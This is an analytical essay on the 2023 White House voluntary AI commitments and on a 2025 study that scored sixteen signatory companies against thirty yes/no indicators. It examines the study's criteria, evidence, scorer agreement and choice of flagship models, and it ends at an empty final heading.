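# Scoring companies' compliance with the 2023 White House AI commitments

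## The eight pledges and the sixteen companies that made them

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies had made voluntary promises about how they would test, protect and explain their systems. Nine more companies made the same promises over the following year. The eight pledges take up only a few pages in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the pledges as the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments.

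In the preamble to the pledges, the administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks of AI would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. When it announced a second group of companies in September 2023, the White House described the pledges as a "bridge to government action". The drafters evidently expected laws to replace the pledges before long, which may explain why several are loosely worded.

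### What the companies promised

The White House grouped the pledges under safety, security and trust. The two safety pledges are about finding dangers and telling others about them.

1. The companies will red-team their models, with their own staff and with outside experts. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a model to find its dangerous behaviour. Five areas are to get particular attention: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; the effects of letting a model use tools or control physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias.
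2. The companies will work toward sharing information, with one another and with governments, about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They will set up or join a forum for developing shared standards.

The security pledges deal with theft and with flaws that survive testing.

3. The companies will protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model. Protection here includes limiting access to staff whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and keeping the weights in a secure environment.
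4. The companies will give outsiders a reason to find and report weaknesses, either through new prizes and contests or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws.

The remaining four come under trust.

5. The companies will develop ways for people to tell when a sound recording, image or video came from AI. The usual word for this is provenance: marks or metadata, watermarks included, showing that AI made the content.
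6. The companies will publish a report on every significant new model, covering what it can do, where it falls short, which uses suit it and which do not, and what safety testing found.
7. The companies will give priority to research on the societal risks of AI, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. The companies will develop and deploy advanced AI to help with "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. They will also support training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

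Two organisations matter for the second pledge, because its most concrete action is joining a forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All sixteen signatories belong to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the US standards agency, NIST, convened.

Some of the pledges call for something that either exists or doesn't, such as a bounty, a published report or membership in a forum. Others only set a goal to pursue. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. The heading of the second commits them to "work toward" sharing information, which a company could keep doing indefinitely without breaking the pledge.

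The text under each heading also makes the pledge narrower than the heading suggests. The fifth pledge covers only audio and visual content, so it does not apply to a chatbot's written answers, and it also exempts the default voices of AI assistants. It applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, which must identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. The third pledge covers only weights that the company has not published. The sixth allows a company to withhold the results of tests for dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The first covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons risks but does not mention nuclear ones, although Wang and colleagues include them in their summary of the pledge.

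Scoring the pledges requires this full text, because short summaries make some pledges broader and others weaker than they are. The White House's September 2023 fact sheet wrote of making sure "that users know when content is AI-generated", without limiting this to sound and pictures as the full text does. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the advocacy group the Electronic Privacy Information Center, weakens the fourth pledge. It lists companies as exploring bug bounties, while the full text commits them to establishing bounties, contests or prizes, or to extending their existing programmes.

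### Three rounds of signing and a change of scope

In July 2023, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* named the first seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A commentator for the think tank CNAS (2023) remarked that this short list still included most of the actors with the relevant expertise. Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple was the last to sign, in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

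The first two groups signed slightly different texts. In the July companies' version, any pledge that mentions particular models applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Those pledges therefore covered no model on the market on the day of signing.

The wording allows two readings of "current", which differ in the later models they cover. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, the clause covers every later model that outperforms GPT-4, which gradually comes to include most of what the leading companies release. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a company has to red-team a model and publish a report on it only when that model takes the overall lead, so a developer that always comes second has to do neither.

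The administration changed the threshold for the second group of companies. In the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the pledges apply to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". A small developer's next model therefore counts if it beats the developer's own best, even if it trails GPT-4 by a wide margin. The administration probably made the change because few of the eight newcomers were about to overtake the whole industry, so the July clause would have committed them to almost nothing on red-teaming, security or reporting. But a signatory still has no model in scope if it never improves on its existing one or builds none at all. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely do not develop models, and they argue that the White House should have fitted the pledges to each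 company's role in the supply chain.

Five of the eight pledges apply only to models or systems that their text describes as "in scope" or "within scope": red-teaming, model weights, outside reporting of flaws, provenance and public reports. The other three, on information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's greatest challenges, have no such restriction and apply to the company as a whole.

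The White House also made smaller edits in September. It added a sentence recognising that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" depending on their roles. It added the qualifier "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" to the list of red-teaming areas, and made both safety pledges subject to privacy law, regulation and contracts. Each edit gives companies another ground for arguing that part of a pledge does not apply to them. It is unclear whether the first seven companies also adopted the September wording. It is also unclear which wording Apple accepted, because the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records that Apple signed but does not include the text.

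### No test, no monitor, no penalty

The White House did not specify in either version what a company would have to do to fulfil a pledge, who would check, or what would happen if the company fell short. In their Associated Press report on the announcement, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. They quoted James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who said that, judging by the past, "many tech companies do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". EPIC also found no method of accountability in the announcement and asked Congress and federal regulators for enforceable rules. Two years later, Wang and colleagues called the lack of a monitor a key design flaw.

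The pledges also let companies keep most of the evidence of their compliance private. Only the sixth, on public reporting, is a promise to publish. The first depends on it, because companies are to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the reports that the sixth requires. The other six do not require companies to show anything. A company could secure its weights exactly as the third pledge describes and never mention it in public. It would have fully kept its word, but outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had done nothing.

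Wang and colleagues concede that a company may satisfy a pledge without leaving public evidence, which is the main difficulty in scoring the pledges. They still think it fair to judge companies on their disclosures, because the companies made the promises so publicly and have so often spoken in favour of transparency. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but a low score shows only a lack of published proof, not a broken promise. For future agreements, they propose a remedy that would take little effort: each company would publish, perhaps six months after signing, an account of what it had done on each pledge and what it had changed because of the pledge.

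### Standing in 2026

In 2026, no working government process supports the pledges, though the government has not cancelled them. Their strongest link to government policy was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which, according to the White House, built on them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). As Wang and colleagues note, the revocation did not undo the pledges, since they were the companies' own promises and the order had not created them. But the White House no longer had an interest in asking about them. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that he expected the Trump administration to put much less pressure on companies to be forthcoming. The pledges are now on an archived government site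 under the label "frozen in time".

The companies intend the pledges to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Federal law has not met that condition, because Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation in September 2026, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The clause does not specify a country, so a company could try to argue that the European Union's mandatory AI Act already covers enough of the same issues. On the more natural reading, the clause refers to American regulation, and the pledges still apply to all sixteen companies, but only as voluntary commitments.

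On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Trump White House agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All of them except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges. The other eleven signatories from 2023 and 2024 did not sign the new agreement. The six companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, work with an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also said they would try to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

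The external auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody was assigned to check compliance. But this accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on the first deadlines, including hiring the auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The administration finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

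The 2023 pledges had no official check, so outsiders assessed whether companies had kept them. For the first anniversary, Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied, but the article gave no scores. Adam Jones assessed the companies on a single pledge. AI Lab Watch is a maintained public tracker of what companies promised and whether they appear to have done it. The fullest attempt is a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues (the "rubric study"), which scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes/no questions drawn from the wording of the pledges, using what the companies had made public by the end of 2024.

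## From pledge wording to thirty yes/no indicators

The pledges contain no rule for deciding when a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own. They divided the text of the eight pledges into 30 indicators, each a yes/no question worth one point, and wrote a criterion for awarding each point. One appendix gives the pledge passage behind each indicator and another gives the criteria, so readers can compare the two and see how much the researchers added.

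One sentence of the seventh pledge, for example, lists several things that companies "commit generally" to do. Wang and colleagues turned it into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. The sentence also mentions managing the risks of AI, but they wrote no separate question about that, perhaps because almost anything a company does could count as managing them.

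The same procedure gave between two and seven indicators for each pledge.

| Pledge | Number | Indicators (short names) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | Internal red-teaming; external red-teaming; coverage of the listed risks |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | Sharing with companies; sharing with government; joining a forum; forum shares information on risks |
| 3. Model weights | 3 | Cybersecurity for weights; insider threat detection; access limited to relevant staff |
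| 4. Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | New bounties, contests or prizes; AI systems in existing bug bounties |
| 5. Provenance | 4 | Marking of audio; marking of visual content; detection tools; work on shared standards |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; safety evaluations; societal risks; adversarial testing |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | Trust and safety teams; AI safety research; privacy; protecting children |
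| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | Research and development; education and training; citizens' understanding of AI |

The number of indicators for each pledge depends on how the White House worded it, not on a judgment of the pledge's importance. The public reporting pledge has seven because its text lists seven things for companies to report, and the model weight security pledge has three because its text names three safeguards.

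### What the excerpts leave out

Wang and colleagues say they took each indicator verbatim from the pledges to stay faithful to the text. The passages they quote do match the White House's wording, but they had to leave others out, and some of those omissions affected scores.

The heading of the seventh pledge commits companies to research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". No indicator covers this research, because all four come from a later sentence in the pledge. Adobe conducts research on fairness in AI, and the scorers cited a survey of bias in language models as evidence, but they gave Adobe no point because they did not consider fairness research to be AI safety research. That distinction is defensible, but it is odd that Adobe got no credit for the first kind of research mentioned in the heading.

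Several smaller promises also have no indicator, so keeping or breaking them doesn't affect a company's score. In the White House text, companies agree that a watermark should identify the service or model that created the content, and that they will engage with civil society and academia on safety standards.

The researchers also scored eight companies against a broader promise than the one those companies made. For the indicator on red-teaming coverage, they quoted the July 2023 list of risk areas and required full coverage of it. The eight companies signed in September, after the White House had added a qualifier, and promised to cover those areas only where relevant. The rubric omits this qualifier. The omission matters most for Adobe and Stability AI, which were both scored on image generators, because a maker of image generators could reasonably argue that self-replication is not a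 relevant risk. However, the qualifier would probably not have earned either company the point, since the scorers found no evidence of coverage at either.

### Empowering trust and safety teams

A trust and safety team is the group in a technology company that deals with abuse and harmful content. The White House did not define the term or explain what it means to empower such a team.

Wang and colleagues require a company to explicitly identify a trust and safety team and to show that the team is in a position to address risks. According to the study's main text, the team can meet the second requirement with adequate resources "and/or" authority, but the appendix of criteria requires both.

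Only Google and Inflection received the point, and the published reasons suggest that the scorers applied the looser version. Google received it because its trust and safety team conducts ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launch, and Inflection because it authorises its safety team to block malicious actors and put safeguards in place. Both reasons are about authority, and neither mentions staff or money. If the scorers had followed the appendix, quite possibly no company would have passed.

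The scorers also applied the naming requirement unevenly. They rejected OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Cohere's Responsibility Council because they found no mention of a trust and safety team, yet their note on Inflection refers only to a "safety team". Salesforce got no point either, although it had paid for user researchers to work on trust and responsible AI, which is at least some evidence of resources.

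A demanding rule makes sense here because most large technology companies employ people to work on safety. If having such staff were enough to earn the point, nearly every company would get it and the word "empowering" would be meaningless. A team has some power if its review is required before launch, but a council that only gives advice may have none. Requiring a particular name is harder to defend, because companies organise this work under many titles.

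### Reporting safety evaluations

The sixth pledge commits companies to publish reports that include "the safety evaluations conducted", and gives dangerous capabilities as an example in parentheses. The criterion is narrower, because the published evaluations must target severe risks, such as those involving CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats or child safety. Tests for toxicity and bias are not enough on their own.

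Because of this rule, several companies got a zero even though they had published evaluations. Cohere's model card, a short document describing a model, gave results on BOLD, a dataset that the company used to test for toxicity and bias. The scorers gave it no point because these tests did not target severe risks. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had each published a technical report with safety results, for Granite 3.0, Phi-4 and Nemotron-4 340B respectively. All three got a zero because the reports had no CBRN results. Apple had published its model's response rate to adversarial prompts and human ratings of harmful output. It also got a zero. The scorers did not explain why in their note, but they presumably applied the same rule.

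Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point. Five more companies would have got it if the scorers had accepted any published safety evaluation. The stricter criterion lowered each of their totals by about 3.3 percentage points.

One argument for the rule is that it prevents double counting. Another indicator under the same pledge already gives a point for reporting on societal risks such as fairness and bias, so without the rule a single set of toxicity tests could have earned two points. Cohere, for example, earned the societal risks point with its BOLD results. The rule also follows the only example the pledge gives in brackets, dangerous capabilities.

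The argument against this criterion is that the companies promised to publish the evaluations they conducted, not to conduct any particular evaluation. A company that tests its model only for toxicity, and publishes everything it finds, has done what the sentence requires. The duty to look for weapons risks comes from the first pledge, where the study already scores it, so a company that skips those tests can lose a point under both pledges. Child safety does not appear in the sixth pledge at all. On balance, the criterion goes beyond the text, though it does pick out something worth knowing. A zero on this indicator means that the scorers found no published tests for severe risks, but the company may have published other safety tests.

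### Strict criteria and lenient ones

Like the criterion for safety evaluations, the one for internal red-teaming is stricter than the pledge. The companies promised internal red-teaming "in areas including" misuse, societal risks and national security, but to get the point, a company must show that its own staff covered all three. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and got no point because the scorers could not tell which risks the exercises covered.

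The criterion on education and training is similar. The companies promised to support initiatives that help students and workers benefit from AI. A company earns the point only if it supports an initiative that is open to all students and workers, long-term, focused on AI literacy and not-for-profit. The pledge includes none of these conditions beyond the general idea of teaching people about AI. The conditions ruled out Anthropic's courses on using its model Claude and a Cohere programme for people with technical backgrounds. The criterion on citizens' understanding of AI is stricter still, and no company met it.

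The researchers required much less for other indicators. To pass on AI safety research, a company only had to produce some research or develop tools for safeguards and evaluations, and twelve of the sixteen did. Wang and colleagues explain that the seventh pledge is worded exceptionally broadly, so they gave points for "constructive steps" that met a minimum standard, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. The researchers also note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

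Lenient scoring makes sense where the promise is vague. If nobody can say what "advancing privacy" requires, a scorer who sets a high bar is largely inventing the requirement, and a company could fairly object. But leniency also gives a single partnership or published paper the same point as a serious programme.

Strict criteria are useful because some promises are so easy to keep that a literal reading would not distinguish between companies. All sixteen got the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to advertise anyway. A stricter criterion separates companies that made a real effort from those that only published a press release, but it may penalise a company for failing to do something it never promised.

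Either approach would have been reasonable if used throughout, but the researchers used both, sometimes within a single pledge. The indicators for trust and safety teams and for AI safety research come from the same sentence and depend on the same words, "commit generally". Two companies passed the first indicator and twelve passed the second, and the criteria probably explain much of that gap. Comparisons between pledges are therefore shaky, since a low average may reflect a strict criterion more than neglect by the companies. Comparisons between companies on the same indicator are safer, because all sixteen were scored by the same written rule.

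### Writing the rules while scoring

Wang and colleagues developed the criteria "iteratively" as they scored the companies and found disagreements among themselves.

The final criteria still show signs of this. One doesn't count Senate testimony as information sharing, and Cohere and Stability AI had both taken part in a Senate forum on AI. Another doesn't count restrictions on access to data and code, which the scorers had found at Inflection when they looked for limits on access to model weights. A third doesn't count bug bounties, which Adobe had, as external red-teaming. Whoever wrote such specific exclusions had very likely seen these cases.

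Companies describe their practices in so many different ways that no one could have foreseen every borderline case. Written rulings on these cases help scorers treat similar ones alike. Under a fixed set of general criteria, each scorer would have had to decide these cases privately, and readers could not have seen the decisions.

When the researchers wrote a new rule, they may have known which companies it would hurt. This could affect the scores even if they favoured no one, because someone who already thinks a company has done little may find a strict reading more natural than a lenient one. The study also does not report whether the scorers rechecked earlier decisions each time they changed a criterion. It would be safer to develop the criteria on three or four companies, freeze the criteria, and then score all sixteen companies from scratch.

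Outside criticism is another safeguard, and the project that inspired the rubric study used it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on 100 yes/no indicators. The researchers sent each company its draft scores and gave it two weeks to object. Eight companies contested specific scores. Most scores stood, but the objections often exposed misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, and the researchers tightened their definitions in response. Wang and colleagues describe no such round of objections.

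*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving every indicator a definition, notes on which practices would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. An advisory board and other AI researchers reviewed the indicators. A similar example for "empower trust and safety teams" would have shown companies what to publish and given scorers something to compare those disclosures with.

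### Yes or no, or a graded scale

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for using yes/no questions. The questions break a pledge into parts, so a scorer can decide whether there is enough evidence for each one. Narrow questions also leave less room for the scorer's opinion. Finally, scoring is simpler when the only choice is between 0 and 1.

Most of this method comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which gives nearly the same reasons for it. Klyman and Bommasani, two of the rubric study's four authors, had worked on both projects. But the method suits the Index better, because the Index measures disclosure itself, and a public document directly settles whether a developer disclosed something. Under the Index's rules, a developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour earns the point on wages, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it does not.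 The rubric study is about whether companies did what they promised, and for most pledges a public document is only indirect evidence of that.

Wang and colleagues concede that yes/no indicators are "potentially reductive". The Index is more specific about what gets lost: a company that discloses something, but not enough, is grouped with one that discloses nothing. The Index partly offset this by usually rounding up when a developer seemed to deserve half a point. The rubric study has no such general rule, and on safety evaluations its scorers in effect rounded down.

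Apple's results suggest how much information yes/no scoring loses. Apple got 4 of the 30 points, or 13%, the lowest company total. For 14 of its 26 zeros, the scorers report that they found no relevant evidence. For the other 12, they mention something related that Apple had done, published or announced, such as red-teaming whose risk areas it did not specify, or a plan to label AI-generated images. If a graded scale had given Apple half a point for each of those 12, its total would have risen to 33%. This is generous, because some of the evidence has little to do with the indicator. Apple would still have come last, since every other company has at least 11 full points, but its distance from the others would have looked very different.

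Some of the same researchers had already tried a graded scale. In June 2023, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) assessed ten providers against a draft of the law. It used a five-point rubric for 12 requirements, with a maximum total of 48 (Tech Brew, 2023), so a provider could earn up to four points on each requirement. The totals ran from 5 to 36, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

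On such a scale, Cohere's toxicity tests might have earned one point out of four for safety evaluations, and Microsoft's broader results perhaps two. Companies that passed could also have received different scores. Amazon got its point for reporting that it had evaluated CBRN threats, but a graded scale could reserve the top mark for companies that published detailed results.

A five-level scale would require many more judgement calls. It has four boundaries where a yes/no question has one, so 30 indicators would need 120 rules instead of 30. For the vaguer pledges, those rules would have little basis in the text. It is already hard to say whether a company has advanced privacy at all, and nothing in the pledge's wording distinguishes level two from level three.

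Wang and colleagues note that more, smaller yes/no indicators can be combined into a finer score, and they have released their scores and reasons so that others can try this. The indicator on safety evaluations could be split into two questions, whether the company published any evaluations and whether it published any for severe risks. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple would then get one point out of two, and the scorers would still only have to answer yes or no. This seems better than a graded scale, but it would give the sixth pledge, on public reporting, eight indicators instead of seven. Public reporting would then count for even more in the company totals unless the researchers also changed how they add up the points.

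## Finding the evidence and deciding each point

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, which required 480 yes/no decisions. A company earned a point for an indicator if they found enough published material to show that the company had met it. It got a zero if the material was insufficient or if they found none.

### What counted as evidence

The researchers aimed to use only information that a company had deliberately published, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards, usage policies and safety frameworks. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They consider this fairer because each company then controls its score by deciding what to publish.

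The drawback is that the scorers mostly had to rely on companies' own statements. If a company wrote that its staff red-team its models, nobody checked whether they did. A company that describes its work well also has an advantage over one that does the same work but describes it badly.

The scorers made some exceptions. They cited NIST's member list as evidence that fifteen of the sixteen companies had joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their points for external red-teaming by taking part in a public challenge, for which the scorers cited a page from the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. These exceptions are sensible, since an organiser's list is better evidence of participation than a company's own claim. But it is hard to see why the scorers would accept a NIST list and not an independent audit of a company's security.

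The cut-off date for evidence was 31 December 2024. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had about five months to publish something, while every other company had at least fifteen. The evidence was more than seven months old when Wang and colleagues first posted the study on 11 August 2025, and it is now nearly two years old.

At least five points rest entirely on pages that the researchers' reference list dates to 2025. Two examples are Amazon's point for including AI in its bug bounty and Inflection's for reporting its model's capabilities. The pages may well have had the same content in December 2024, but companies often edit web pages without notice, and archived copies would have removed the doubt.

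Some of the evidence is also older than the pledges. Meta earned two points, for work on society's greatest challenges and for education, with posts from 2022. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children with a 2019 announcement by the child-protection organisation Thorn. Counting such evidence is defensible, because a company can keep a promise by continuing what it already does, but it means that a point is not evidence that the pledge changed anything.

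### The search

The researchers first went through each company's public materials by hand and picked out the documents most relevant to the pledges. They prioritized documents explaining how the company assesses and reduces the risks of its generative AI, or how it governs itself internally.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a script that sent a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search service, for each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They asked what the company had "done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit under" the indicator, and included the indicator's text. They also asked for a concise answer, links to all the sources and nothing from before 2023. They had also tried search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and chose Perplexity because it was the best at finding relevant documents they did not already have.

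The researchers opened every link themselves to judge whether the document was relevant, then compiled the results of both searches into a set of sources for each pair. They did not use Perplexity for the scoring. They reviewed hundreds of documents and have published the scripts and the compiled sources.

The script's main benefit is that it applies the same 30 questions to every company. A researcher searching by hand might look harder for evidence about Google than about Inflection, or give up sooner on a company that seems careless. The phrase "might fit under" is also broad enough to bring in loosely related material, which a person can then reject. However, the script searches with the wording of the pledges, so it could miss a company that does what it pledged but calls it something else.

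Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are not exhaustive. Companies take documents down, put them several layers deep on their websites, or never summarise what they have done about their promises. Missing a document could lower a company's score but would rarely raise it, so the scores are probably somewhat lower than the companies' published records warrant.

### How often the scorers agreed

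Two of the four authors independently scored all 480 pairs, and each gave a source and a quotation for every score. They gave the same score for 363 pairs, or 75.6%. All four authors discussed the remaining 117 and settled on a final score for each.

Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement". But two people answering yes/no questions often agree by chance, so researchers commonly report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this. Kappa is 0 when scorers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

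The study does not include a kappa, but a rough one is easy to work out. In the final scores, companies received 53% of the available points. Suppose that both scorers also awarded points at that rate, but at random. They would both say yes in 28% of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and both say no in 22% (0.47 × 0.47), so they would agree about half the time. The actual scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, which is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement:

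kappa ≈ (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.5

A kappa of 0.5 is "moderate" on a widely used scale, where "substantial" starts just above 0.6. The 0.5 is only an estimate, because Wang and colleagues don't report how often each scorer initially awarded points. It isn't very sensitive to that rate, though: if both scorers had awarded points 65% of the time, kappa would be about 0.46.

The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to the pledges' ambiguous wording and to differences in how detailed the companies' documents were. They also revised the criteria while scoring, so some disagreements probably arose before the criteria were final. A new pair of scorers using the final criteria might therefore agree more often. Both scorers worked from the same compiled sources, so their agreement can't show whether the search missed any documents.

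This matters most when two companies have similar scores. The 117 disagreements come to about seven per company, and each point is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total. If the four authors' discussions had settled these disagreements no better than a coin toss, luck would typically shift the gap between two companies by about 6 percentage points. A gap would have to reach roughly 13 percentage points before luck became an unlikely explanation. The discussions were surely better than a coin toss, so these estimates are pessimistic.

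In the study's table of individual scores, OpenAI has 25 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. A few borderline decisions could have put these four in a different order, so OpenAI's first place doesn't mean much. The same is true near the bottom, where Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI have 11 points each, Scale AI has 12 and Cohere has 13. The 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large to explain this way.

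### Nineteen exercises and no point

A company could publish relevant information and still earn no point. For example, Salesforce described 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones in a 2024 progress report on the White House pledges. The internal exercises earned no point because the scorers could not tell what they covered.

Salesforce had met the other half of the criterion by distinguishing internal exercises from external ones. The scorers also gave it no point for external red-teaming, because they could not tell whether the two exercises were structured and organised. It got no point for covering the full list of risks either. Salesforce therefore scored 0% on the first pledge, although it had reported 21 exercises.

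Salesforce's zero follows from the written rule. If its internal exercises did cover misuse, societal risks and national security, as the criterion requires, one more sentence saying so in the progress report might have earned the point. Salesforce's zero counts the same as Palantir's, even though the scorers found no relevant evidence of any red-teaming by Palantir.

Adobe, Apple, IBM and Inflection also described some internal red-teaming but did not get the point because the scorers could not tell what the red-teaming covered. The scorers seem to have been more lenient with Amazon and Microsoft. For Amazon, they noted only that staff manually red-team AI systems, including its Titan model. For Microsoft, they noted a team that looks for safety and security vulnerabilities in its latest generative models. Neither note mentions societal risks or national security, but both companies got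 the point. The companies' documents may contain more, but it is hard to see from the notes alone why Amazon and Microsoft passed and Salesforce failed.

### Credit despite conflicting conduct

The scorers did not deduct points for conduct that worked against a pledge, so Meta kept its point for protecting children despite the encryption on its platforms. Wang and colleagues say they did this to set a consistent baseline for all the companies.

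The alternative would have been to judge the overall effect of everything a company does that affects children, which two scorers could hardly do for sixteen companies. Meta's case is especially awkward because the promise to protect children is in the same sentence as a promise to advance privacy, and end-to-end encryption helps with privacy. If the scorers had taken a point away for encryption under the child protection indicator, Meta could reasonably have asked for credit under the privacy indicator.

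Still, this rule and the restriction to companies' own publications both favour companies that publicise their good deeds. A company can gain a point by announcing a partnership but will rarely lose one for behaving badly elsewhere. The points under the seventh pledge, on societal risks, therefore show only that a company took some helpful step. Wang and colleagues write that the vague wording, and the difficulty of judging a company's conduct as a whole, made them question whether such high-level commitments are meaningful.

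### One flagship model per company

Some indicators are about a particular model, such as whether the company has reported the model's limitations. A large company may have dozens of models, so the researchers chose one flagship per company as of 31 December 2024. This was the model they judged "most salient and/or capable", based on how the company described it. For Palantir and Scale AI, which mostly do not build models, they chose a software platform instead.

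They take this approach because the White House text focuses on companies' most advanced models and because many companies build most of their AI products on their flagship model. They accept that the pledges may also cover other models.

The scorers did not always keep to the flagship, as the examples in the last column of this table show.

| Company | Flagship model or system | A point that depended on something else |
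|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Firefly Image 3 | Marking of audio: Content Authenticity app |
| Amazon | Nova | Internal red-teaming: Titan |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Limitations: Claude 3 model card |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models | – |
| Cohere | Command R+ | Capabilities: Command R |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | Appropriate uses: Gemma |
| IBM | Granite 3.0 | – |
| Inflection | Inflection 3.0 / Pi 3.0 | – |
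| Meta | Llama 3.3 | Marking of audio: AudioSeal |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | Existing bug bounty: Copilot |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | – |
| OpenAI | o1 | Detection tool: DALL-E 3 |
| Palantir | AIP | – |
| Salesforce | XGen | Appropriate uses: Einstein |
| Scale AI | Donovan | – |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Capabilities: Stable Diffusion 3 |

Many of these substitutions are harmless. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's report was an addendum to the Claude 3 model card, so it made sense to read the two together. The substitutions for Microsoft and Google are more difficult cases.

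The argument that companies build their products on their flagship model is weak for Microsoft, because Phi-4 is a small language model and Copilot, Microsoft's best-known AI product, relied largely on OpenAI's models. Choosing Phi-4 affected Microsoft's score, because the scorers found no results on CBRN threats in the Phi-4 technical report and no reporting of societal risks. But Microsoft did make Phi-4 itself, and using an OpenAI model would have been no better, because Microsoft could have earned points for reports that OpenAI wrote.

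The scorers list Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship, although Google had announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 and Gemini 2.0 that December. Two of Google's points also rest on documents for Gemma, a separate family of smaller models whose weights anyone can download. For the point on appropriate uses, the scorers refer to a "model card for Gemini" but cite the Gemma model card. For the point on inappropriate uses, they appear to have relied on the Gemma policy on prohibited uses. Removing both points would lower Google's total from 77% to 70%. That would probably be too harsh, because Google's general policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI could have earned the second point.

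Whether the scorers considered only a company's flagship or its whole range mattered most for Apple. Cohere, IBM and several others received all four provenance points by default because their flagships do not generate sound or images. Apple's flagship is also a family of language models, but the scorers considered its other products too and gave it none of the four points. If they had looked only at the flagship, Apple would have scored 8 points instead of 4. Their decision fits the pledge, which covers any of a company's publicly available systems within scope. However, they gave Amazon its point for marking audio simply because Nova has no audio features, and did not mention Amazon's other products.

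### Is silence a failure?

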